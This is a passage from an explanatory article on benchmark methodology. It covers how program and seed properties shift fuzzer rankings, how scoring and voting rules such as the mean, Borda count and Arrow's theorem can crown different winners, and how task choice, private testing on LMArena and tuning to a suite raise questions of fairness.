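Larger programs and better seeds led to more coverage. The rank correlation with final coverage was 0.74 for program size and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the number of seeds and their initial coverage. These properties helped some fuzzers more than others, so the ranking changed with them.

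LibFuzzer ranked worse on larger programs and with seeds that were larger, slower to run or covered more code. AFL ranked better when the seeds covered more code. Entropic's rank had no statistically significant relation to any of the properties, even though Entropic is based on LibFuzzer.

Program size had the largest effect. Going from the smallest of the 11 programs to the largest improved AFL++'s rank by about one place and worsened LibFuzzer's by about one. That combined shift of two places is large because there are only four ranks.

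The shares of equality and inequality tests made no discernible difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on magic bytes, because the seeds came from years of fuzzing and probably got past many such checks already. The four fuzzers also didn't include a specialist like RedQueen or Angora.

### The regression

To separate the effects of the fuzzer from those of the programs and seeds, Wolff and colleagues used a regression, which fits a formula to the data:

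R = α + Σ_p β_p X_p + Σ_f γ_f Y_f + Σ_p Σ_f ω_pf X_p Y_f.

R is a fuzzer's predicted rank, and lower is better. LibFuzzer is the reference, and α is its predicted rank on a program of median size with seeds at the lowest level of each property. X_p is how many places a program or corpus lies above the reference level for property p, and β_p is how much each place changes LibFuzzer's rank. Y_f is 1 for fuzzer f and 0 for the others, so γ_f is the effect of switching from LibFuzzer to f.

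The last term, the interaction, lets a property affect some fuzzers more than others, and ω_pf is the extra effect of property p on fuzzer f. Without this term, a larger program would change every fuzzer's predicted rank by the same amount, so their order could never change.

When the 11 programs are ordered from smallest to largest, the model predicts that LibFuzzer's rank gets worse by 0.12 with each step up in size. AFL++'s predicted lead over LibFuzzer is 1.1 ranks at the median program and grows by 0.22 with each step. The lead is therefore zero at the smallest program, five steps below the median, and 2.2 ranks at the largest, five steps above.

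Wolff and colleagues recommend AFL++, Entropic or AFL over LibFuzzer for medium and large programs. On smaller programs with small or fast seeds that cover little code, the gap narrows considerably, and they found that Entropic performs best, followed by AFL++ and LibFuzzer.

The model's averages hide large differences between programs. When the seeds covered more code, AFL++ did better relative to Entropic on the image library libjpeg-turbo but worse on libpcap, which captures network traffic. When Wolff and colleagues let every effect differ by program, the model fit considerably better, explaining 81% of the variation in ranks. Adding terms to a regression improves its fit to the data it was built from, so the 81% doesn't show how well the model would predict ranks on a new program.

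The evidence on program size is also limited, because the 1,056 runs used 264 seed corpora but only 11 program sizes. If the larger programs also have deeper branching or more complicated input formats, we can't tell from the regression which of these features helped AFL++.

### Generated programs or real ones?

FeatureBench avoids that problem because two of its programs can differ only in depth. If a fuzzer is much slower on the deeper one over 20 runs, depth is almost certainly the cause. But nobody needs to test these programs in practice, and real software combines many obstacles.

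FeatureBench results can differ greatly from results on real software. AFL solved all 103 of FeatureBench's branching, loop and recursion programs, and its successor AFL++ solved 87. Yet on FuzzBench's real programs in 2024, AFL++ ranked first among six fuzzers and AFL was far behind. The FeatureBench comparison counted bugs found within two hours, while the FuzzBench comparison measured code coverage. Even so, it would be a mistake to choose between AFL and AFL++ by their FeatureBench totals, which depend heavily on how many versions of each obstacle the designers generated. All 16 of AFL++'s failures were on long loops and recursion.

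Real programs avoid this artificiality, but some of their properties are hard to change one at a time. It is hard, for example, to double a real program's size without changing anything else about it. Other factors are easier to isolate: an evaluator can replace the seeds without changing the program, as in the lcms example, or slow the program down by inserting delays.

Wolff and colleagues make more use of such controlled experiments in the April 2025 revision of their paper, now called *Fuzzing* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022). They use them to establish that a single property causes a change in the results, and they use random variation with regression for properties they can't change in isolation. Using both methods, they identified several new properties that can significantly affect which fuzzer does better. The data published with *Fuzzing* (Wolff, 2025) come from an experiment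 with injected delays, another with seeds generated by AFL and LibFuzzer, and a larger one on many properties of programs and seeds.

If these explanations are right, a program's properties should help someone choose a fuzzer before running any. Zhang, Fioraldi and Balzarotti (2024), in *On Understanding and Forecasting Fuzzers Performance with Static Analysis*, trained a simple machine-learning model that uses an analysis of a program's code to suggest how to configure a fuzzer for it. On 11 of their test programs, the suggested configuration improved on the baseline more than AFL++, LibFuzzer or Honggfuzz did.

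## Can the same results produce different winners under different scoring rules?

In the four-task example, each of the three systems can come first, depending on how the organiser combines the scores. The tasks, their weights and the scores themselves stay the same.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 69 | 69.25 | A |
| Median | 65 | 70 | 69.5 | B |
| Geometric mean | 69.0 | 68.4 | 69.1 | C |
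| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 | C |

None of these rules can rank a system above one that dominates it. The choice of rule, like the choice of tasks, therefore matters when each system is ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

### What each rule rewards

The mean counts a point the same on every task, so A's very high score on task 1 makes up for its low scores on tasks 2 and 3. This is reasonable when points are interchangeable. If the scores are success rates and the weights match how often a user does each kind of job, the weighted mean is the share of jobs the system will complete.

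The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of tasks is even. It describes typical performance and protects the ranking from extreme scores, such as those on a few Atari games. But it hides failures. B's score on task 4 could fall from 56 to 0 without changing its median, so the median is a poor choice when failures have serious consequences.

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. An improvement from 10 to 12 counts as much as one from 50 to 60, because both are increases of 20%. This suits scores that are ratios, such as how many times faster one program runs than another. The geometric mean also favors consistent results like C's, which range only from 64 to 74, and a single score of zero makes the mean zero.

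The mean rank ignores margins, so losing a task by one point counts the same as losing it by 20. C wins because it comes first on one task and second on the other three. The rule makes sense when the scores are in units that can't be compared, such as seconds and percentages.

The Borda count is another version of the same rule. On each task, a system gets one point for every system it beats, which gives C five points in total, A four and B three. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) notes that MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers, uses the Borda count. The Borda count produces the same ranking as the mean win rate, another common rule.

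### Tasks as voters

The Borda count began as a voting method, and researchers have since borrowed many others from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. They treat the systems as candidates and each task as a voter that ranks them.

Different voting methods also produce different winners in the example. Plurality counts only first places, so A wins with two. The Dowdall rule gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and A wins again, by 2.67 to C's 2.5. If the winner is the system with the fewest last places, C wins because it never comes last.

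The analogy between tasks and voters is imperfect, because voters in an election usually count equally on the grounds that people have equal rights, while an organiser is free to give tasks different weights. A ranked ballot also doesn't record how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, which a score table often does. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls losing this information the main disadvantage of voting methods.

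Another method is to compare the systems in pairs, where the system that does better on a majority of tasks wins the pair. In the example, C beats B on three of the four tasks, while A ties with both. No ranking fits these results, because if A ties with both B and C, then B and C should also tie.

Comparing models by a majority of metrics can even produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues give an example that compares three language models on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and answer length. GPT-4 is more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gives shorter answers. Qwen1.5 is more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. But GPT-3.5 is faster than GPT-4 and gives shorter answers, so each model loses to another by two metrics to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

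### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to benchmarks. Suppose there are at least three systems and a finite number of tasks, at least two, and the scoring rule uses only each task's ranking of the systems. Then no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

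- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If X is at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z.
- Weak Pareto: if every task ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders those two, not on where other systems rank.
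- Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose preference for one system over another always decides their overall order.

A standard proof uses the idea of a decisive group of tasks. A group is decisive if, whenever one system ranks above another on every task in the group, it also ranks above it overall. The group of all tasks is decisive by the Pareto condition. The conditions also imply that if a group determines the order of one pair of systems when all other tasks give the opposite order, it is decisive for every pair.

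A decisive group of tasks can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks three systems X, Y, Z from best to worst, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and all the remaining tasks rank them Z, X, Y. Both parts put Y above Z, so Y finishes above Z. If Y also finishes above X, the second part alone decided that order, because every other task puts X above Y. Otherwise, X is at least level with Y and so finishes above Z, even though only the first part ranks X above Z. In both cases, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the argument leaves a single decisive task, which is a dictator.

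The mean rank satisfies every condition except independence. In the example, C has a rank sum of 7 and A has 8, so C leads because lower is better. Without B, C and A each come first on two tasks and second on two, so they tie. B had ranked between them on task 3, which made C's advantage there two places instead of one.

Adding a system can reverse the order of two others. Suppose the developer of A enters a weaker version, D, that scores 80, 50, 50 and 67. D does worse than A on every task and comes last overall. But it ranks between A and C on tasks 1 and 4, which pushes C down a place on both. A now leads with a rank total of 8 to C's 9, where lower is better. Under the mean score, adding D would not change the order of the other systems.

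The same thing happens with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. Claude-3-Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth. After they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

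### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings usually have some structure. For example, the systems may fit on a line such that each voter has a preferred point and ranks systems lower the further they are from it in either direction. If the rankings are "single-peaked" in this way and the number of voters is odd, majority comparisons always produce a consistent ranking.

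Gordienko and colleagues compared three models on questions about human aging and found that a different model ranked first on each metric. GPT-4-1106 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-4-0613 on answer length, and GPT-3.5 on speed. GPT-4-0613 is the clear choice because it also ranked second on accuracy and speed, so it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

They then tested many combinations of models, metrics and subjects. Majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% for three accuracy metrics but 81% for one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. But most comparisons involved only a few models, and helpful structures such as single-peaked preferences were less common in larger sets. These results are therefore less reassuring for a leaderboard with 100 entries.

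### Diversity and sensitivity

In 2024, Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings change in practice, which Arrow's theorem does not predict. They compared two properties of each suite across seven suites that ranked models by mean score and eleven that ranked them by win rate.

The first property, diversity, is how much the tasks disagree about the ranking:

Diversity = 1 − 12S/(n²(m³ − m)).

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. A model's rank sum is the total of its ranks across the tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and their average. Diversity is 0 if all the tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if their rankings are unrelated. In the four-task example, the rank sums are 7, 8 and 9, so S is 2 and diversity is 0.94.

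The second property, sensitivity, is how far the overall ranking can move when the ranking on each task stays the same. For suites that use the mean score, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers on each task. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task but preserves their expected order. For suites that use the win rate, they ranked the top 20% of models and then added some of the others. In both cases, an algorithm searched for the changes that would disrupt the ranking most.

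| Suite (ranked by mean score) | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More diverse suites were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 across suites that used the mean score and 0.61 across those that used the win rate. In more than half of the win-rate suites, at least one model moved half the maximum distance or more.

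The more the rankings differ from task to task, the more the choice of weights tends to matter. This is a pattern in the data, not a theorem, but it makes sense because if every task ranks the systems in the same order, each system beats all those below it on every task, and changing the weights can't alter the order.

Adding random labels to a task has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the task's weight, though Zhang and Hardt call these label changes irrelevant. Their main test allowed a task to lose 99% or more of its influence, so large changes in some rankings are unsurprising. In a milder test, where each task kept at least half of its correct labels, 13% of pairs of models on OpenLLM still changed order.

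### Rules that use the scores

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use the scores themselves. A's mean is 0.75 points higher than C's whether or not B takes part. The disadvantage is that the result depends on how the organiser scales the scores.

The geometric mean avoids part of this problem. Doubling every score on one task multiplies all the systems' geometric means by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking still depends on where the scale starts. If the organiser adds 20 points to every score in the example, A overtakes C.

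Organisers often put all tasks on a common scale by giving the worst system on each task 0 and the best 100. In the example, C then has the highest mean, with 50.5 to A's 50. Without B, A and C tie at 50, just as they do with ranks. The scale depends on which systems take part, so independence fails again, which the organiser hoped to avoid by using scores. Setting 0 and 100 at fixed limits, such as no correct answers and all correct answers, avoids this problem.

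### New rankings from old leaderboards

Researchers have also applied voting rules to existing leaderboard scores. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems in total. It is very hard to compute for many systems, so they used the Borda count as an approximation. The Kemeny consensus can also fail to pick a single winner. In the four-task example, three rankings tie for the fewest disagreements, with A first in one and C first in the other two.

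On XTREME, a multilingual suite of language tasks, the system with the third-highest mean score came sixth under the Borda count. The two rankings still agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82, and the same system came first in both. Agreement was higher on GLUE and SuperGLUE, at 0.92 and 0.91.

The results differed more between rules when Colombo and colleagues started from the scores on individual test items. They compared the mean with two versions of the Borda count, one that combined all the items at once and one that first produced a ranking for each metric. On eight of nine datasets, each of the three methods produced a different winner.

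*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) tested eight voting rules. Under plurality and the Dowdall rule, the human baseline on GLUE rose 13 places from its rank by mean score, to second, because humans had the best score on several tasks and both rules reward first places heavily. The same two rules put humans first on SuperGLUE. The claim that models had overtaken humans on these tests, common by 2022, therefore depended partly on ranking by the mean.

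Voting rules have their own drawbacks. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE entries tied with others. Rofin and colleagues also started with two random entries, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of existing entries changed. The average was 9.1 changes for the Dowdall rule, 8.0 for the Borda count, 2.8 for the Copeland rule, which subtracts pairwise losses from wins, and zero for the mean.

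Some winners stay the same when the scoring rule changes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied nine voting rules to eight programs that play Atari games. No two of the 54 games produced the same ranking, yet Rainbow came first under all nine rules. On AgentBench, a 2023 suite of eight tasks for AI agents, GPT-4 came first under all nine rules and under the suite's own scoring rule. Compared with each rival separately, both Rainbow and GPT-4 won more tasks than they lost.

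### Nash averaging and its successors

Nash averaging calculates task weights so that copies of a task can't distort the ranking. But it doesn't satisfy independence either, because the weights depend on which systems are compared. For the eight Atari programs, it gave weight to only four of the 54 games. When *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* added a human and a player that moved at random, the method again gave weight to four games, but only one of them was from the original four. On AgentBench, it gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the one task that GPT-4 didn't win, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a slight change in the scores can change the weights abruptly.

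Marris and colleagues extended protection against copies to comparisons with more than two sides. For example, a vote between two models' answers on LMArena can be treated as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses the prompt. The method searches for a joint plan under which players would gain as little as possible by switching to another choice. A model's rating is the average change in a player's result from always choosing that model instead of following the plan. Ratings are never above zero, and higher is better.

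Marris and colleagues prove that these ratings always exist, are unique and don't change when someone adds copies of a model or prompt, so nobody could raise a model's rating by submitting the same favorable prompt many times. As with Nash averaging, however, a prompt that is common because many people need it gets no extra weight.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) questions whether the top places should go to the models with the highest overall ratings. It considers users who try only the top three models. If 40% of them dislike all three, it may be better to replace one of the three with a model that this group likes. The best set of three models can therefore differ from the three highest-rated models.

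### Which metric should count?

The organiser also has to decide what to measure. Rofin and colleagues compared seven small language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. DeBERTa performed best, but it needed more computing power than most of the others. When they gave performance 40% of the weight and the other two criteria 30% each, the weighted Borda count put DistilBERT first. When they used the same results and weights but ranked the models on each criterion separately and then combined the three rankings, ALBERT came first.

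Fuzzers are mainly scored by either code coverage or the number of bugs they find. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran each of ten fuzzers 20 times on each of 24 real programs, for 23 hours per run. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which were grouped automatically. Two engineers then checked the groups by hand and identified 235 distinct bugs. The analysis left out seven programs in which at most two fuzzers found any bugs.

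Coverage and bug counts were very strongly correlated, with an average Spearman's rho of 0.91 across the other 17 programs. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by each measure, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.50.

Böhme and colleagues also compared the fuzzers in pairs, counting only programs where the two fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bugs found. The fuzzer with better coverage was not the one that did better on bugs in 11% of these programs at a significance level of 0.05, 14% at 0.001 and 4% at 0.0001. They put the disagreement at 10% to 15% of programs in their introduction, and at 10% to 20% in their detailed results, which include other measures of coverage and bug finding.

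Coverage and bugs found are strongly correlated over the course of a run because neither total can fall, so they naturally rise together. The two measures can still rank a pair of fuzzers differently, because that ranking compares one fuzzer's totals with another's.

Suppose two fuzzers are checked after 1, 6 and 23 hours. Fuzzer X has covered 5,000, 5,400 and 5,600 branches and found 2, 4 and 6 bugs. Fuzzer Y has covered 5,300, 5,800 and 6,100 branches and found 1, 2 and 4 bugs. For each fuzzer, coverage and bug count rise together, so their rank correlation is perfect. Yet at all three times, Y ranks first by coverage but second by bugs found.

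Scoring by code coverage and scoring by bugs found can produce different winners because running a faulty line doesn't always trigger the bug. An image converter might crash only if the image is unusually wide and an earlier step has already set a certain option. A fuzzer gets full coverage credit the first time it runs the faulty line, but it may need thousands more attempts to cause the crash. One fuzzer may use those attempts to explore new code, while another keeps testing code it has already reached.

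Agreement on 89% of programs is also less impressive than it sounds. If one fuzzer wins on most programs by both measures, the measures will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At the 0.05 level, the average kappa was 0.53, which Böhme and colleagues classify as weak. It rose to 0.87 at the 0.0001 level, but only 11 of the 45 pairs of fuzzers had enough programs with such clear differences.

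Some disagreement would remain even if everyone judged fuzzers by the bugs they found. Ranking fuzzers by how quickly they found their first bug and ranking them by how many bugs they found gave results with a correlation of only 0.67. More runs wouldn't make coverage and bug counts agree either. When Böhme and colleagues increased the number of runs from 20 to 60 on ten programs, the agreement between the two measures barely improved.

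## What makes a choice of tasks unfair, and who makes it?

A comparison can be fair in three different senses:

- Neutral choice: the organiser chose the tasks without regard to who would win.
- Representative tasks: the tasks match the use that the ranking is supposed to describe.
- Equal treatment: all systems got the same resources and the same chances to prepare.

Suppose a company that makes a video player wants to rank four fuzzers. It picks ten programs at random from a catalogue of open-source software and runs every fuzzer on the same computer for 24 hours. The choice is neutral and the fuzzers are treated equally, but if the sample contains no video software, the company learns little about testing its player. It could instead use its own three video programs, which match its needs exactly. But if one fuzzer's developers have had those programs for a year and the other developers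 have never seen them, the fuzzers are not treated equally.

Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, the forerunner of FuzzBench, is neutral but may not be representative. Klees and colleagues note that its 25 programs weren't tied to any particular fuzzer. But Google designed it to check that fuzzers could still find certain known bugs, mostly within seconds or minutes, and ordinary fuzzing is much harder.

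### Authors who pick their own test programs

Researchers who introduce a new fuzzer usually choose the target programs, rival fuzzers, starting files and time limit for its evaluation, and they also hope it will win. Klees and colleagues found problems in all 32 evaluations they examined. Most evaluations used a few hand-picked programs, and only two papers discussed how the programs were collected. The most widely shared targets, a group of tools called binutils, appeared in only four papers, and the versions varied.

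Klees and colleagues retested AFLFast to see how much such choices matter. Its designers had tested it on six programs and found crashes in three: nm, objdump and cxxfilt. When Klees and colleagues ran those three from an empty starting file, as the designers had, AFLFast again found more crashes than AFL. But the two fuzzers showed no statistically significant difference on gif2png and FFmpeg, which other teams had used. The starting file also mattered. On nm, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs from an empty file, but only 24 from a small non-empty one, where AFL found 23.

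Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked in *SoK* whether practice had improved. They read 150 papers, drawn at random from 289 that leading conferences had published between 2018 and 2023. These papers used 753 different target programs, and 76% of the programs appeared in only one paper. Most of the papers (61%) didn't use any established benchmark suite.

Authors also choose which fuzzers to compare theirs against. In 30 of the 150 papers, they left out at least one relevant state-of-the-art fuzzer. In another four, they left out the fuzzer they had modified to make their own, so readers couldn't tell how much the modification had helped.

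Unequal treatment was less common. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers in which the fuzzers had unequal computing resources. In four of these, the new fuzzer got extra time to prepare, for example to analyze the target program before the timed run began. In another, it ran on twice as many processor cores as its rivals. One team ran every fuzzer on the same number of inputs rather than for the same length of time, which favors slow fuzzers. The fuzzers also started from different files in eight papers, although in three of these a fuzzer's design or limitations explained the difference.

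Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims.

| Fuzzer | Problem with the original evaluation | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| MemLock | The authors lowered a memory limit for one program and didn't mention it in the paper | The claimed crashes appeared only with the lower limit |
| DARWIN | The version of the rival MOPT may have lacked some mutations by mistake | DARWIN had the highest coverage on 4 of 18 programs, compared with 15 of 19 in the paper |
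| FuzzJIT | The version of the rival Fuzzilli was probably out of date | FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less code than Fuzzilli, not 16% to 33% more |
| EcoFuzz | The authors counted "paths" instead of the usual code coverage | EcoFuzz covered less code than AFL on all three programs |
| PolyFuzz | In the published files, PolyFuzz has 58 starting files for one program and a rival has 39 | PolyFuzz's files covered more than three times as much code before fuzzing began |
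| FishFuzz | The coverage score included extra checking code that only FishFuzz tracked | On cxxfilt, a standard measurement cut its lead over AFL++ from 8.44% to 1.69% |
| Firm-AFL | The baseline used an older version of AFL | The check confirmed only part of the results, and the baseline did better in one case |
| SoFi | The authors counted rejected bug reports as vulnerabilities | Developers had rejected all seven reports about current browser engines |

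Hardly any of these problems come from the choice of target programs. Even on a neutral and representative suite, a fuzzer can gain an advantage if it is compared with an outdated rival or given better starting files.

Schloegel and colleagues chose these eight papers because something about the evaluations had caught their attention, so the results don't show how often fuzzing papers in general would fail the same check. Some of the findings are also open to dispute. The PolyFuzz team replied that they had given every fuzzer the same starting files but hadn't kept the files. DARWIN still ranked above AFL and MOPT overall, though by less than its paper reported.

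### Research communities and their standard tasks

Authors aren't completely free to choose their tasks, because reviewers expect results on certain benchmarks. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, became one of these benchmarks for language models. Dehghani and colleagues checked every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models, and found that all of these papers reported GLUE results.

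Seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to compare two or more texts, for example to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this format favors Transformers. A Transformer can read both texts together and relate each word in one to every word in the other. A model that reads each text separately has to summarize the first without knowing what the second contains.

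This advantage can be hard to use in practice. A search engine that read a query together with each of a million documents would have to run the model a million times. If the model reads texts separately, the search engine can process the documents in advance and run the model only on the query. So a high GLUE score may partly reflect a convenient test format rather than a better understanding of language. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different but equally plausible set of tasks might have encouraged work on other designs, such as convolutional networks.

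This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Transformers later did very well on tasks with a single text too, so the format of GLUE can't explain all of their success. But nobody can rerun the field's history with other tasks to see what a rival design would have achieved with the same investment.

GLUE's creators published it before most of the models it ranked existed, so they can hardly have chosen the tasks to help those models. The complaint is that a benchmark with seven comparison tasks out of eight doesn't represent language understanding in general.

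A standard benchmark can also stay in use despite known flaws. SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a model could often get the right answer from only one of the two sentences, yet authors working on this kind of inference practically had to report SNLI results.

### Developers who tune to a known suite

An initially neutral suite can become less neutral once developers know what is in it. Wolff and colleagues report "serious concerns" that this happened with AFL++ and FuzzBench, which had run more than 100 experiments on AFL++ within about two years. They credit FuzzBench with helping AFL++ and Honggfuzz improve rapidly, but warn that developers can unintentionally fit a fuzzer to a suite.

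This can happen without any intention to cheat. A developer tries a change, runs the benchmark and keeps the change if the score goes up. The developer can't tell from the score alone whether the change would help on almost any program or helped only because the suite's programs have something in common, such as their size or the kind of starting files they come with.

Developers can also tune a fuzzer to the time limit. In *some fuzzing thoughts* (gamozolabs, 2020), the security researcher Brandon Falk describes an experiment in which making fewer changes to each input worked better in long runs. Falk suspects that many fuzzers are now tuned to the usual limits of 12, 24 or 72 hours, although someone who fuzzes for a week might need different settings. Klees and colleagues found that on nm, with non-empty starting files, AFL was significantly ahead of AFLFast after six hours and behind after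 24.

The 100 experiments gave AFL++'s developers plenty of opportunity to tune it to FuzzBench, but they don't show that tuning inflated its rank. A direct test would compare its lead on FuzzBench with its lead on similar programs that the developers had never used. AFL++ came only third in Paaßen and colleagues' comparison on contest programs, which is consistent with an inflated rank on FuzzBench, but that comparison measured speed instead of code coverage and included different rivals.

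*A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU hours to measure how AFL++ had changed over the years, and found that progress in code coverage had largely stalled. Schiller's (2026) dissertation compared six years of AFL++ versions and found that some performed worse than earlier ones. Both conclude, partly from talks with AFL++'s maintainers, that fuzzing needs more realistic benchmarks.

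The review also found that AFL and AFL++ had adopted little of the research that extends them. The main obstacles included results that others couldn't reproduce and improvements with little practical benefit. Wins in published comparisons therefore often did not lead to improvements in the fuzzers people use.

### Operators who control access

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) has no fixed set of tasks, because the people who vote on its anonymous models write their own prompts. But the operator still decides which models take part, how often each one appears, and what the models' developers get to see.

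*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private versions in the first three months of 2025, while academic labs had none.

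Some companies' models also appeared much more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. Developers whose models appear more often get more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% between them.

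Several members of the team work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that their experience as entrants prompted the study.

### How much did private testing help?

Publishing only the best of several versions raises a score because users may really prefer that version, and because it may also have been lucky with its votes. The size of the advantage depends on how widely the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of 20 is on average 1.87s above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25s above it.

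In one passage, Singh and colleagues estimate that testing 20 versions of a model and publishing only the best score adds about 50 points. In another, they estimate a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates only about 11 points for 50 versions, after 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while LMArena's figure implies about five.

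LMArena and Singh's team were partly measuring different things. LMArena explains in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that its simulation used identical versions, whose scores can differ only by luck. Singh's team assumed that the versions also differed in quality. LMArena objects that they chose the amount of variation arbitrarily.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is right, but a company that can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage fades as new users vote on the published model.

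If voters really prefer one version of a model, new votes won't remove its advantage. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them, though chance could explain some of that gap. LMArena thinks that helping companies find the version people like best is useful. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will choose models that suit the leaderboard's voters but are no better elsewhere.

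In another experiment, they raised the share of a model's training examples that came from the leaderboard from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on the leaderboard's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

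### What has changed on the leaderboard

LMArena denied having an unstated policy of favoring certain companies. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as it liked within the system's capacity, and that larger companies develop more models. But it also promised to state explicitly that all providers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

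LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included that statement and promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that LMArena had withdrawn without notice, while its official list included only 47.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) adds a safeguard against lucky scores. If a provider tested a model privately, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. LMArena had originally planned to do this only when a provider tested more than ten models in parallel.

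Arena has not adopted the two strictest proposals by Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a provider can test, for example to three at a time. Providers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test ends. Arena also still gives them conversation data from these tests. All providers now have the same written permission, but a company with 27 versions to test can benefit much more from it than a company with one.

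### The case for shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark can be fairer than letting authors choose their own tasks, even if its tasks are somewhat arbitrary. An author who can pick any seven programs from a list of 20 has 77,520 possible suites to choose from, and a shared suite removes that choice. Tasks that an organiser fixed years ago are also neutral towards a system that didn't exist then, at least until its developers start tuning it to them.

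Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has no well-established set of tasks. Researchers can therefore fit the benchmark to their model, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery". They criticize benchmarks but also credit unified ones with helping to bring about major breakthroughs in machine learning, though nobody knows how much progress other benchmarks would have brought.

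There is also evidence that reusing a test does less harm than theory suggests. Researchers who keep adjusting their models after seeing results on the same test questions can overfit to those questions, so that the scores eventually stop reflecting real quality. But when researchers made new test sets for some popular datasets, they found less overfitting than they had feared. Another study found no significant overfitting of this kind in classification contests on Kaggle, a competition website.

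This evidence is about new questions for the same task. It doesn't show that a model would keep its rank on a different task, so it addresses the worry about memorised tests better than the complaint about GLUE.

A shared suite limits authors' choice of tasks only if they use all of it. Klees and colleagues found that the designers of three fuzzers had tested them on only 126, 63 and 17 of the 296 contest programs in one suite.

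### Deliberate selection or honest choice?

Suppose one developer tests a new fuzzer on 20 programs and reports only the seven on which it wins. Another uses seven programs every day while building a fuzzer, keeps the changes that improve its results on them, and reports the results on all seven. Only the first developer selected results deliberately, but their published tables could be identical. A reader would need records of the unpublished runs, or a list of programs the developer chose in advance, to tell the two cases apart.

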